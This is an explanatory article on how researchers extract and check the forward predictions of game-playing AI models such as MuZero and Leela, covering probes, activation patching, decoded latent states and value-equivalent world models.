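# Reading the forward predictions of game-playing AI models to check their planning

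## What it means to read a game model's predictions of the future

A game-playing AI model takes in a position and outputs a move. Most of the strong ones are neural networks, which turn the position into long lists of numbers and pass these through many layers of arithmetic. The intermediate numbers, called activations, change with every new position, while the network's weights are set in training and stay fixed during play. Several such programs play chess, Go and shogi better than any human, but it is hard to tell from a move how the program chose it. A chess network that sacrifices a knight may have computed the checkmate that follows, or it may just have learned that knight sacrifices near an exposed king tend to win.

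Researchers try to tell the two apart by extracting a model's predictions of the coming moves and comparing them with something they can check. Games are convenient for this because the rules fix exactly what each move does, and a strong engine (a program that calculates moves by searching) can usually find the best continuation.

### The parts of a game model, on a small board

Noughts and crosses is complex enough to illustrate the parts. In the position below, X holds two opposite corners, O holds the centre, and it is O's turn. The digits mark the empty squares.

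```
X | 2 | 3
4 | O | 6
7 | 8 | X
```

Any of the edge squares 2, 4, 6 and 8 holds the draw. A corner loses, though it takes some calculation to see why. O on 3 threatens to complete the diagonal, so X must block on 7, and X then threatens to win on both 4 and 8. O can stop only one of them. (A move is one action by one player, which chess players call a ply or half-move. The best sequence of moves for both sides is the principal variation.)

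A model's *policy* gives each available move a probability. Suppose training has made a network favour corners, so that its policy gives 0.3 to each corner and 0.1 to each edge. The *value estimate* is the model's prediction of the final result, or of the total future reward in games that give rewards before the end. If a loss counts as 0, a draw as 0.5 and a win as 1, the correct value for O is 0.5 now and 0 once O has taken a corner.

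A *world model* is a learned component that predicts the next state, the reward or both from a state and an action. Given the board above and the action "O on 3", an accurate model returns the board with O on 3 and X to move. *Unrolling* the model means applying it repeatedly, feeding each prediction back in, and the resulting sequence is a *rollout*. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as a short loop in which the policy picks an action, the world model returns a new state and a reward, and the program adds all three to a list and starts again from the new state. From the board above, a rollout might be O on 3, X on 7, O on 4, X on 8, and a win for X. Mistakes are also fed back in, so if the second step misplaces a mark, the third starts from an incorrect board.

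Monte Carlo tree search combines these parts. It explores possible move sequences one at a time and favours those that have looked promising. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes the version in MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own world model. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves through the tree of explored positions until it reaches a new one. The network supplies a policy and a value for the new position. The algorithm then uses that value to update two records for every move on the path: how often the search has tried the move (N) and the average value found below it (Q). Older versions estimated a new position's value by playing random moves from it, but MuZero uses its learned value estimate instead (*What model does MuZero learn?*, 2023).

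At each fork the search takes the move with the highest score. Leaving out a logarithmic term that is tiny at small visit counts, the score is

score = Q + 1.25 × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N),

where P is the policy's probability for the move. Say the search has made 16 visits from the position above. Eight went to square 3 and turned up mostly losses, for an average of 0.1. Two went to square 2 and averaged 0.5. The second term happens to come to 0.17 for both moves, since the corner has the higher probability but also more visits. The scores are then 0.27 for the corner and 0.67 for the edge, and the next simulation goes to the edge. After a few hundred simulations the edges have most of the visits, and the program picks its real move in proportion to visits. The search has corrected a policy that leaned the wrong way.

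### Models with a world model and models without one

AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, searched using the rules of the game, which its programmers supplied, while MuZero searches using a learned world model. Both store the candidate lines of play in memory as separate objects, so anyone with access to the program can list them.

Other models have no component that takes a position and a move and returns the next position. The policy network of the chess engine Leela, run without its usual tree search, turns a position into move probabilities in a single pass. The DRC agent plays the puzzle game Sokoban without a learned simulator or a search procedure. If these networks predict future moves, the predictions are somewhere in their activations, and researchers have to infer them.

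This work often uses Sokoban, a puzzle game played on a grid. The player moves up, down, left or right and pushes a box by stepping into it, as long as the square beyond the box has no wall or other box in it. The player cannot pull boxes. To solve a level, the player must get every box onto a target square.

A careless push can therefore ruin a level for good, which is why researchers use the game to study planning. But playing it well doesn't prove that an agent plans. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) sort agents into explicit planners, which use a simulator or world model, implicit planners, which lack one but behave as if they planned, and non-planners. They count DRC as an implicit planner partly because it plays better with more computation per move. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*,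 Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) argue that mechanisms other than planning could produce the same behaviour, so they examine the agent's activations.

### Look-ahead, search and planning

People use these three words loosely, and the evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

*Look-ahead* means using information about possible future moves to choose the present one. If a network gives square 3 a low probability because its activations represent X's reply on 7, it is looking ahead, even if it represents no other line. *Search* is look-ahead that compares several lines, such as the one starting on 3 and the one starting on 2. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) report look-ahead along a single line of play and state that they did not test whether the network compares lines.

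*Planning* requires more than prediction. Bush and colleagues say an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence how it acts. They note that this is close to how the term is used in neuroscience and in classical AI, where planning is a search for actions that lead to a goal. It is looser than the usual definition in reinforcement learning (training by reward), which requires a world model. Chung and colleagues use the stricter definition, under which a network with no world model cannot plan in the full sense, regardless of what researchers find in its activations.

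A correct move doesn't establish any of the three. A network that has learned the rule "if X has opposite corners and O has the centre, play an edge" will find the drawing move on the board above every time, without representing X's reply or anything after it. Chess has many such shortcuts. Jenner and colleagues give the example of the knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once. A fork is often a good move, and a network could learn to play it from the positions of the pieces on the current board.

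Language models that play noughts and crosses show something similar. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports a case where the board had two Xs, one O and six empty squares. The model's written reasoning described two Os and a single empty square, yet the model chose an optimal move. It therefore did not calculate that move from the board it had described.

One remedy is to pick positions where the familiar pattern gives the wrong answer. Bush and colleagues built Sokoban levels in which a box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor. The obvious push puts the box on the target but blocks the only way to another box at the far end. Habit is a less likely explanation for success on such levels, but it remains possible because a network could also learn the pattern "keep corridors open".

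### Three ways to get a prediction out

The direct way to read an explicit world model's predictions is to unroll it and look at the result, but many world models do not predict boards. MuZero's predicts a *latent state*, the list of numbers by which a network represents a position internally. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the model only to make the policies, values and rewards computed from that list accurate, and did not require the list itself to match the real position. To see a board, researchers have to train another network, a decoder, that turns latent states back into positions, and a blurred or wrong picture may then be due to an error in the decoder.

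For a network without a world model, researchers often train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a chosen fact from the activations. They run the network on thousands of positions, store the activations and label each position with that fact, such as the square of the opponent's next move. They fit the probe on some of the positions and test it on the rest, without changing the network. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes one weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the largest sum.

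A probe's accuracy means little without a comparison, such as the same kind of probe trained on a network with random weights. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, points out that probes recover a good deal even from such networks. Bush and colleagues compare their probes with ones given only the raw board, which shows how much a probe can compute without the model. Belinkov also describes scrambling the labels and retraining the probe; if it still does well, it is memorising. Labels can leak into the probe's input too. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) studies an image generator that draws its chess move on the board. When the opponent recaptures on the square where the model has just moved, a probe could get the reply right by finding the drawn mark, so the researchers leave such squares out.

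Belinkov stresses that even a clean probe result shows only that the information is present, and the network may not use it. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), probes detected the opponent's future moves in Leela, but interventions gave no conclusive evidence that those moves affected its choice of move.

Intervening means changing an activation and watching the output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the well-known case of Othello-GPT, a small network trained only to predict legal moves in Othello games. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. Probes nonetheless recovered the full board from its activations, and when the researchers edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the real one. This case concerns the present position, not a future one, but it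 shows why people like to have evidence from both probes and interventions.

The bluntest intervention is *ablation*, which removes a component or sets it to zero to see what changes. *Activation patching* is more selective: it replaces one activation with the value it takes on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, explains it with three runs of a language model. In the first, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations. In the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum run with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named.

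For chess, Jenner and colleagues run the network on a puzzle and on a "corrupted" copy with a small change, such as an added or removed piece, that alters which move is best. To test whether the activation for one square is necessary, they copy it from the corrupted run into the clean run and measure how much support the right move loses. Copying from clean to corrupted instead tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show that the two tests can disagree. If a network needs components A and B together, corrupting either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one doesn't fix it. If either A or B is enough, corrupting one changes nothing, but restoring one fixes the answer. So a patch without effect does not prove that a component is unused, since another may be doing the same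 job. Patching also traces only what differs between the two inputs, so it misses components that treat both boards alike.

### What a change in log odds amounts to

Studies of this kind usually report effects as changes in *log odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability of the move. A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, and 90% has about 2.2. Adding d to the log odds multiplies the odds, p/(1−p), by e^d, and the new probability is the new odds divided by 1 plus the new odds. If a move starts at 50%, a drop of 1.88 in log odds takes its odds from 1 to e^−1.88, or about 0.153, and its probability to 0.153/1.153, or about 13%.

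| Probability before | After a drop of 1.5 | After a drop of 1.88 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 94% |
| 90% | 67% | 58% |
| 50% | 18% | 13% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 1.7% |

The same drop on this scale can change a move's probability a lot or barely at all, depending on the starting probability. Jenner and colleagues illustrate their results with the 50% row, close to where a given drop looks largest. From a starting probability of 99%, the network would still play the same move. Heimersheim and Nanda still prefer this kind of scale because components inside a network tend to add fixed amounts to the raw scores (logits) from which it computes probabilities. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending only on the starting probability.

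### Four standards to hold a prediction against

Once a prediction is out, it needs something to agree or disagree with. Researchers have used four things, and they test different properties.

The strictest standard for checking a prediction is the true next state under the rules. This tests whether a world model has learned how the game works, but not whether it is used for planning, since a perfect simulator would pass even if it were never used to choose moves.

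Comparing a model's predictions with the best line found by an engine tests whether the model has found the right continuation. A mismatch is hard to interpret, because a weak player may look ahead carefully along a bad line. Jenner and colleagues therefore kept only puzzles that Leela solves, since there is no reason to expect it to represent the best line in puzzles it fails.

Checking predictions against the agent's own later behaviour avoids that problem, since a bad plan still counts as a plan if the agent carries it out. But this check has other problems, because an opponent may reply unexpectedly, and a program like MuZero searches again at every move, so it can abandon a line it had planned to follow. The agent's behaviour may also be easy to guess from the board alone, so the baselines used for probes matter here too.

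The agent's own value estimate can be used to check whether its evaluation of the predicted future is consistent with the move it makes. However, the prediction and the evaluation can agree and both be wrong.

Suppose that, on the small board from earlier, a model's rollout is O on 3, X on 4, O on 7, and O wins. Every move is legal and every resulting board is correct, so the rollout follows the rules. But it departs from the best line twice, because O should not take a corner and X should block on 7. If the model then plays 3, the rollout has correctly predicted the model's behaviour for one move, but it becomes wrong as soon as a competent opponent blocks. If the value estimate after O's move is 0.9, the prediction and the evaluation agree even though the position is lost for O.

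Real models can also make inaccurate predictions that are still useful for planning. Chung and colleagues deliberately gave their Sokoban agents a world model that was too small, and in one of its predicted sequences a box moves straight across a wall. They forecast the next five actions of agents that search with the model from those agents' internal plans, and forecast the other agents' actions by simulating them inside the model. The forecasts based on internal plans generally lost less accuracy. They suggest this is probably because tree search needs good values and rewards but can tolerate wrong predictions of the board. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) likewise found that MuZero's predictions become less accurate over longer simulations while its play remains effective.

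The opposite split occurs in Leela. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) collects puzzles in which the network's middle layers arrive at the winning move but its final output is a different move. The later moves of the winning line can be read from the activations, so the prediction agrees with the engine even though the network's output does not. The prediction also usually agrees with the network's own value estimate, which is higher after the winning move than after the network's preferred move in 97.0% of these puzzles.

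## Turning MuZero's predicted positions back into boards

MuZero's search tree stores positions as latent states. In full-size Go, each latent state is a stack of 256 grids, each with one number per board point, and no grid has an assigned meaning such as "black stones". A decoder can turn latent states back into boards, but how researchers train it can affect what the boards look like.

### The three networks

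Schrittwieser and colleagues built MuZero from three neural networks. The *representation network* turns the real position and some recent history into a latent state. The history is the last eight boards for Go and the last hundred for chess, because some chess draws depend on much earlier positions. The *dynamics network* is MuZero's world model. It takes a latent state and a move, and returns the next latent state and any reward for the move. The *prediction network* takes a latent state and returns a policy and a value estimate.

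In the noughts and crosses position above, O is to move. The representation network encodes the real board only once, at the start of the search, however deep the search goes. To consider O on 3, the dynamics network combines that latent state with the move "O on 3", and the prediction network computes X's likely replies and a value from the result. To consider X's block on 7, the dynamics network combines its own previous output with the move "X on 7".

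All three networks learn together from recorded games. The training program picks a position, encodes it and unrolls the dynamics network for five moves, using the moves that followed in the real game. This produces six latent states, one for the starting position and one after each move. For each of them the program computes

loss = policy error + value error + reward error

and it adjusts all three networks to reduce the sum. The policy should match the move probabilities that tree search arrived at in that position, and the value should match the final result. Board games give no rewards along the way, so the third term drops out. In Atari video games the value target is the reward over the next ten steps plus an estimate of what comes after.

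No term in this loss compares a latent state with a board, so the networks can drop any detail that doesn't affect future moves or the result. Late in a game of noughts and crosses, for example, other marks may have already blocked every line through a particular mark for both players. Whether that mark is an X or an O no longer matters, and a latent state could leave that out without increasing the loss. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls such a model value-equivalent, because it only has to get rewards, values and policies right.

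### Two latent states for the same position

There are two ways to get a latent state for a position five moves ahead: wait until the position arises and encode it, or unroll the dynamics network from the current position. The two latent states can differ, even though they represent the same position.

In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained small MuZero agents on MountainCar, a control task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The real state consists of a position and a velocity, and the latent state had four numbers, so the researchers could plot most of it in three dimensions. The encoded states formed a bent and stretched version of the real grid of positions and velocities, although the training did not require this. For one successful run, the researchers plotted both the states encoded from the real observations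 and the states the model predicted by unrolling from the start. The unrolled states moved into a completely different region from the encoded ones, and the same thing happened in repeated experiments. The researchers attributed this to the training loss, which has no term to keep the two sets of states close together.

This drift is not necessarily an error, since the prediction network might compute the same policy and value from two very different lists of numbers. De Vries and colleagues also "blindfolded" their agents by giving them the real state only at intervals, so they had to rely on unrolled states in between. All the agents still solved the task with ten steps between observations, although training had unrolled only three. So the ordinary agent's unrolled states were good enough to act on despite the drift.

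De Vries and colleagues tried two additions to the loss. One penalises the distance between the unrolled state and the encoded state. An agent trained this way still solved MountainCar with up to 200 steps between observations, though this result comes from a single run. The other adds a decoder and penalises errors in the decoded state. Both sped up learning on MountainCar without improving the final result, and neither helped on CartPole, a pole-balancing task that gives a reward at every step.

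### Training a decoder along with the agent

A four-number latent state can be plotted, but the latent state of a board game is far too big for that. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (November 2024, revised July 2025), Hung Guei and three colleagues in Taiwan used a decoder instead. They trained one MuZero agent for each of five games: the board games Go (on a 9×9 board) and Gomoku (in which players try to get five stones in a row on a 15×15 board), and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong.

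The decoder is roughly the representation network in reverse. During training it turns each of the six latent states from a five-move unroll into a picture, and the program compares the pictures with the real boards or screens. The full loss is

total loss = MuZero loss + λd × decoder loss + λc × consistency loss,

where the consistency loss pulls unrolled states towards encoded ones, much like the distance penalty in the MountainCar study. The weights λd and λc set how much each addition counts. The researchers used 1 and 0 for the board games. For Atari they used 25 and 1, because the more complicated screens needed more encouragement.

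These agents are much smaller than DeepMind's. The board-game networks have 3 residual blocks (standard units of several layers each), compared with 16 in the original, and they learned from searches of 16 simulations per move instead of 800. A full-size MuZero could well make more accurate predictions.

Guei's team first decoded latent states from the representation network, with no unrolling. For positions from recent training games, the Go and Gomoku stones were in the right places in the examples shown, and the outlines on the Atari screens mostly matched, with exceptions such as blurry ghosts in Ms. Pacman and a missing ball in Breakout. Results were worse for positions from the beginning of training, when the agents still played badly and reached positions that the finished agents rarely meet. Blurry stones appeared on empty points, and some of Breakout's bricks vanished.

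The ball is more likely missing because the decoder left it out than because the latent state has no record of it. The same agent scores about 359 points a game, which would be very hard without some information about where the ball is. A ball also covers only a few pixels, so leaving it out adds little to the decoder's loss.

### Predictions 1, 5, 10 and 20 moves ahead

The researchers then unrolled the dynamics network and decoded the results after 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps. They supplied the moves from the real game at each step, so the model did not have to predict them. The comparison tests whether the model has learned the effects of moves, but not whether the agent would go on to play the lines in its own search tree.

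In Go and Gomoku, the reconstructed boards were still good after a few predicted moves but blurry by 20. Gomoku had some faint misplaced stones even before the model predicted any moves, which the researchers attribute to its larger board. The Atari pictures got worse sooner, mainly in small and moving parts: the paddle and bricks in Breakout, Pacman and the ghosts, the ball in Pong, and the score displays in all three.

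*Demystifying MuZero Planning* links the contrast to how complicated the screens look. The games also differ in how much of the next position the input moves determine. In Go, the dynamics network receives every new stone as a move and only has to place it and remove any captured stones. In Ms. Pacman, it receives the player's actions but not the ghosts' movements. The network is also deterministic, so it cannot represent several possible ghost positions as separate outcomes.

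The researchers also unrolled the model over whole games, from the first position to the last. They compressed the real and decoded pictures to a few dimensions and plotted each game as a path. For the board games, the decoded path stayed close to the real one to the end, despite individual mistakes. For Atari, the paths stayed close only when the model restarted from a real screen five steps earlier. The researchers suggest this is because training unrolls the model for five steps.

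They also measured the errors over 500 recent games and 500 games from early in training. They compared the pictures and rewards with the real game, and the latent states, policies and values with the network's own output on the real position. A small value error therefore means the model evaluates an imagined position about as it would the real one, but both evaluations could be wrong.

All these errors generally grew with the number of unrolled steps, less so in the board games than in Atari, and they were larger for the early games. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, the errors levelled off after about 100 steps. In Go, the latent-state error sometimes fell as the game went on, which suggests that the opening is harder to predict than the later stages. Errors in Go and Gomoku also rose and fell from move to move, and were larger for the second player's moves. Pong's value and reward errors spiked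 at regular intervals because the model predicted points slightly too early or too late.

### Illegal moves and finished games in a Gomoku search

A real MuZero search also includes moves that were never played, some of them illegal. AlphaZero's search gets the legal moves from a simulator at every position and stops when a game ends. MuZero's search gets the legal moves only for the real current position, so deeper in the tree it can place a stone on an occupied point or continue after someone has won. Schrittwieser and colleagues allow this because the network quickly learns to give hardly any probability to moves that never occur in its training games.

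Guei's team decoded such a tree from a Gomoku game in which Black was about to win. The decoded boards were accurate when the moves were legal and the game was still going or had just ended. They became blurry after a stone was placed on an occupied point or when the search continued past the end of the game. In one branch, Black completes five in a row, the search continues, and White then completes a row too. White's move isn't allowed because Black has already won, and the value estimate rightly continued to favour Black, even more strongly further down the branch.

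These impossible positions make up more of the search tree near the end of a game and in larger searches, as the search runs out of sensible moves. To see how much harm they might do, the researchers took 500 recent games, unrolled the model for 100 steps past the end of each, and compared its value estimates with the real result. The estimates stayed accurate for about ten steps.

The original MuZero's training partly explains this result, which the researchers call surprising. Schrittwieser and colleagues treat a finished game as a position that never changes, so the network learns to repeat the same value whatever happens next. If Guei's agents were trained in the same way, they practised this for up to five steps past the end of a game, and repeating the value for the other five or so steps is generalisation. Either way, the latent state after a finished game seems to preserve who won,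 which is all the MuZero loss requires, but not where the stones are. A researcher would expect the search to go wrong here after checking only the decoded boards, and would miss the errors in those boards after checking only the values.

*NashDreamer* (2026), which applies a learned world model to games with hidden information, includes a tool that checks predicted positions across a game tree. The tool unrolls the model along the agent's policy and compares each predicted position with the true one, including the legal moves and whether the game continues. Each node is green if its largest error is below 0.2, orange from 0.2 and red from 0.5, with a label naming the prediction that failed. The tool skips any move that a player gives a probability below 5%, so it doesn't check the unlikely moves on which the model has trained least.

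### How averaging can cancel errors

To choose a move, MuZero's search relies on Q, an average of estimates, rather than on a single distant position. This average can be more accurate than the individual estimates.

Suppose a line is worth 0.6 to the player throughout, and the model's estimates at four positions along it are 0.80, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.40. The errors range from 0.10 to 0.20, but the average estimate is 0.5875, which is close to the true value. If the estimates are instead 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.80, the average is 0.7625. The errors are the same size as before, but averaging does not remove them because all four estimates are too high.

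To see which case applies to MuZero, Guei's team compared the average value of N consecutive unrolled positions with the average value of the same positions encoded directly. They used N = 1, 15 and 30. In the board games, 15 is about the average depth of a search with 400 simulations, and 30 corresponds to more than 10,000 simulations.

In Go, single estimates got worse the further the model unrolled, while averages over 15 or 30 positions had much smaller errors. The researchers think this is because the model overestimates some positions and underestimates others. Gomoku showed a similar trend, with errors levelling off at around 0.2. Averaging made no real difference in Pong, where the errors stayed within a limited range but seemed consistently biased in one direction.

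*Demystifying MuZero Planning* then connects this to a known theorem about tree search. If the results below each move average out to that move's true value, the chance of choosing a wrong move falls to zero as the number of simulations grows. The researchers write each of MuZero's estimates as μ + δ, where μ is the true value and δ the error, so the average after many simulations is μ + Δ, where Δ is the average error. The theorem still applies if Δ shrinks to zero. To argue that it does, they assume that individual errors tend to grow with depth but that the average error tends to fall as the search adds more estimates.

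The argument depends almost entirely on the second assumption, and the evidence for it is limited. The Go and Gomoku measurements show a tendency to fall, which is weaker than a fall to zero, and Pong does not show the effect at all. The measurements also follow lines from real games, while a search spends part of its time on moves that neither player would make, and *What model does MuZero learn?* found the model unreliable at evaluating unfamiliar ways of playing.

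*Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026) divides the error in a MuZero-style search into three parts: error from the world model, error from the value estimates at the ends of the searched lines, and random variation between searches. Only the random variation is zero on average by definition. More simulations can reduce it, but they are not guaranteed to reduce the other two parts.

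A constant error can still be harmless. If the model overrates every available move by 0.16, the best move keeps the highest rating. This may partly explain why Pong's lopsided errors do so little damage, although Pong is also an easy game for these agents.

### When more search makes play worse

Guei's team tested whether more search can hurt, which would show that averaging doesn't always work. They gave the finished agents different numbers of simulations per move. The Go and Gomoku agents improved with more simulations, and the Pong agent played equally well with any number because its score was already close to the maximum. But the Breakout and Ms. Pacman agents got worse once the search ran to thousands of simulations. The researchers suggest that value errors from long unrolls had built up until they misled the search.

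DeepMind's larger agents showed a milder version of the same contrast. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues let MuZero search for up to 10 seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than in training, and it played about as well as AlphaZero, which had a perfect simulator. In Atari, average performance across the 57 games stopped rising at around 100 simulations and fell slightly with more.

Bad unrolling is a plausible cause, but Guei's experiment can't isolate it, because a larger search also relies on more value estimates and tries more unusual moves. One way to separate these causes is to replace the learned world model with the real game, as Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) did with their own MuZero agents in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. In Ms. Pacman, searching with 625 simulations in the real game more than doubled the score. This suggests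 that the learned model was a serious limitation there, though the simulator also revealed hidden information, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

Their results for Minipacman, a simplified version of the game, point to a second cause. In mazes that the agents had not seen in training, scores began to fall at 125 simulations with the learned model and at 3,125 with the real game. Since scores eventually fell even with a perfect world model, errors in the policy or the value estimates must also have contributed. The researchers then replaced MuZero's usual search with one that tries every move in turn, still using the real game, and performance collapsed. They conclude that the value estimates are poor for moves the agent rarely plays. The usual search mostly avoids such moves because the policy gives them low probabilities. But in the score formula given earlier, the bonus for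 an untried move grows with the total number of visits, so a large enough search eventually tries them.

*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) came to a similar view for simulated robots and related control tasks. It adds search to MR.Q, an agent that normally acts on its learned policy alone, and examines why performance suffers. The world model's error, whether over one step or longer unrolls, did not correlate with how well search performed. But value estimates became too high in nearly every task once search replaced the policy. The researchers suspect that search leads the agent into situations for which it has no reliable estimates. MR.Q is not MuZero, so the result does not establish what went wrong in Breakout, but it is a reason not to judge a planner by the quality of its decoded predictions.

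### Does the decoder reveal the predictions or change them?

Unlike a probe, Guei's decoder changes the model it reads, because its loss also trains the representation and dynamics networks. These networks can reduce the decoder loss by storing more of the board in the latent state, even if the agent doesn't need it to play. A sharp decoded board could therefore come from information that an ordinary MuZero would have discarded.

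To check whether the decoder affected playing strength, the researchers trained a second agent for each game with λd set to zero. For the board games, the agents with a decoder played 200 games against those without, whose Elo rating was fixed at 1000. (A lead of 89 Elo points means winning about five games in eight.) The Atari figures are average scores over 100 games.

| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
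|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Go (Elo) | 1089 | 1000 |
| Gomoku (Elo) | 1049 | 1000 |
| Breakout | 358.90 | 383.17 |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,528.70 | 3,732.80 |
| Pong | 19.65 | 20.07 |

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* treats the two versions as comparable, which seems fair. The differences go in both directions, and even the larger ones may be due to chance variation in training. When the researchers trained eight Go agents with different weights for the two added losses, the ratings ranged from 919 to 1131 with no clear pattern. The Atari agents without a decoder still used the consistency loss, so neither column shows results for an ordinary MuZero on those games.

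But two agents can play equally well even if one's latent states store the complete board and the other's store only what it needs to choose a move. In the Breakout agents, picture quality and play were only loosely connected. With the consistency loss on, raising the decoder weight from 1 to 25 turned mostly incorrect pictures into much better ones, while the average score went from 384 to 359. The latent states may have come to hold more of the screen, or the decoder may just have become better at reading what was already there. Joint training improves both at once, so we cannot tell from the pictures which explanation is right.

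There is other evidence that a decoder changes the model. Hamrick and colleagues added a similar loss to MuZero in five environments. MuZero started improving sooner in four of them, though final scores stayed about the same. In Acrobot, where a jointed arm has to swing itself upright, a version of MuZero that used deep search only to compute its training targets earned no reward without the extra loss. The researchers infer that its world model had been too poor for that search and that the decoder loss made it more accurate. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) argues from theory that losses that pull predicted latent states towards encoded ones, as Guei's consistency loss does, can help a model learn how the game works before its value estimates are any good. However, the model that best satisfies such a loss is also the best one for predicting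 values only under certain conditions.

Guei's decoded boards are therefore good evidence about the agents Guei's team trained, and weaker evidence about MuZero as DeepMind built it. The MountainCar plots come from an unmodified agent and show that its latent state recovers much of the real one even when the agent is trained without a decoder, but the real state in that task is only two numbers. A more direct test for Go would be to train an ordinary MuZero, freeze its weights, and only then fit a decoder to its latent states. Clear boards 10 moves ahead would show that the latent states kept the positions of the stones even though the agent was never trained to reconstruct them. Blurry boards would be harder to interpret, since the information might be missing or the decoder might have failed to extract it.

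## Testing MuZero's predicted rewards on moves it would not make

Blurry decoded boards may do MuZero no harm, but to plan well it does need to predict how much reward each line of play will bring, including the lines it ends up rejecting. Jinke He and three colleagues, most of them at Delft University of Technology, tested those predictions in *What model does MuZero learn?*

### The right values from a wrong model

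A value-equivalent world model only has to get the values right. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, define this for a chosen set of policies. They count any rule for choosing actions as a policy, not just the one a network has learned, so "way of playing" is a closer description. Each way of playing has a real value, which is the total reward it would collect on average in the real game. It also has a value inside the model, which is what it would collect if the model's predictions were true. The model is value equivalent for the set if, from every state,

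value in the model = value in the real game

for every way of playing in the set.

Such a model can be quite wrong about the world. Grimm and colleagues built some for Four Rooms, a small grid of connected rooms, and followed the best way of playing in one of the models. The route included many diagonal steps, which the real grid doesn't allow, but the errors balanced out and the values were still right. In *Dual-Frontier*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that a model can be wrong about every transition and still have exact values. For example, if a game ends on one of two squares with the same reward, a model that always predicts the wrong square still gets the values right. They also prove that if two actions are almost equally good, a tiny error about what happens next can reverse their order.

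Grimm and colleagues prove that the best plan in a model is also the best plan in the real game if the model gives the right value for every deterministic way of playing, meaning every rule that always takes the same action in the same state. This is a demanding condition, since even a game with two actions and ten states has 2^10 = 1,024 such rules. If the model has the wrong value for just one of them, the guarantee can fail. That rule might be the only optimal one, and a model that undervalues it will lead the planner to something worse.

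MuZero's training has a much weaker guarantee. Grimm and colleagues show, under an assumption about how value errors are spread across states, that reducing MuZero's loss also reduces an upper limit on the model's error, but only for the agent's current policy (its way of playing). They tried to extend the guarantee to more policies by storing earlier versions of the agent's policy and training the model to get their values right too. The median score over 57 Atari games rose by a small but significant amount.

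### Scoring a predicted sequence of rewards

The Delft study starts from a state and a sequence of actions. The real game returns the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and unrolling the model gives the predicted rewards u₀, u₁, u₂. Later rewards count for slightly less, by a discount factor γ just below 1. The *value prediction error* is the gap between the two totals:

error = | (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) − (u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + …) |

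This leaves out MuZero's estimate of what happens after the last action, so a good value estimate can't hide a bad world model.

Here is an example with invented numbers, two actions and γ = 0.9.

| Actions | Real rewards | Real total | Predicted rewards | Predicted total | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | 1, then 1 | 1.90 | 1.0, then 0.9 | 1.81 | 0.09 |
| right, right | 0, then 3 | 2.70 | 0.2, then 1.0 | 1.10 | 1.60 |

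To score a whole way of playing, the researchers average the gaps over all the sequences it might produce, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose an agent plays "left, left" 90% of the time and "right, right" the other 10%. The error is 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 1.60 = 0.241. For an agent with the opposite habits it is 0.1 × 0.09 + 0.9 × 1.60 = 1.449, six times as large, although the model is the same. (The absolute value comes after the averaging, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel. Here both totals are underestimates.)

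### From the agent's own play to unfamiliar play

The researchers trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, in which the player pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They trained another 30 on Lunar Lander, in which the player fires a spacecraft's engines to land it, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They used a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, so that each action had a single correct outcome. They saved each agent at several stages of training.

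The researchers first tested the model on the agent's own play, where it should do best because it learned from that play. They ran the model up to 10 steps ahead in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout, as far as it was unrolled in training. Errors were close to zero for the shortest sequences and grew with length, so the model was not fully value equivalent even for the play that had produced its training data.

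They then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two games. That makes 256 sequences from each state, many of which no sensible player would choose. They ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to play them. The less likely a sequence was, the larger the error, in all three games and throughout training. The pattern became clearer later in training, possibly because the agents had become more predictable and rarely tried other actions.

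Unfamiliarity may not be the whole explanation. Pushing a cart the same way eight times can topple the pole, and the moment of a fall might be hard to predict even for a model trained on many falls. The last of the three tests is less open to this objection because it uses ways of playing that the agents actually adopted. The researchers took the model from one stage of training and used it to evaluate the same agent's play at other stages.

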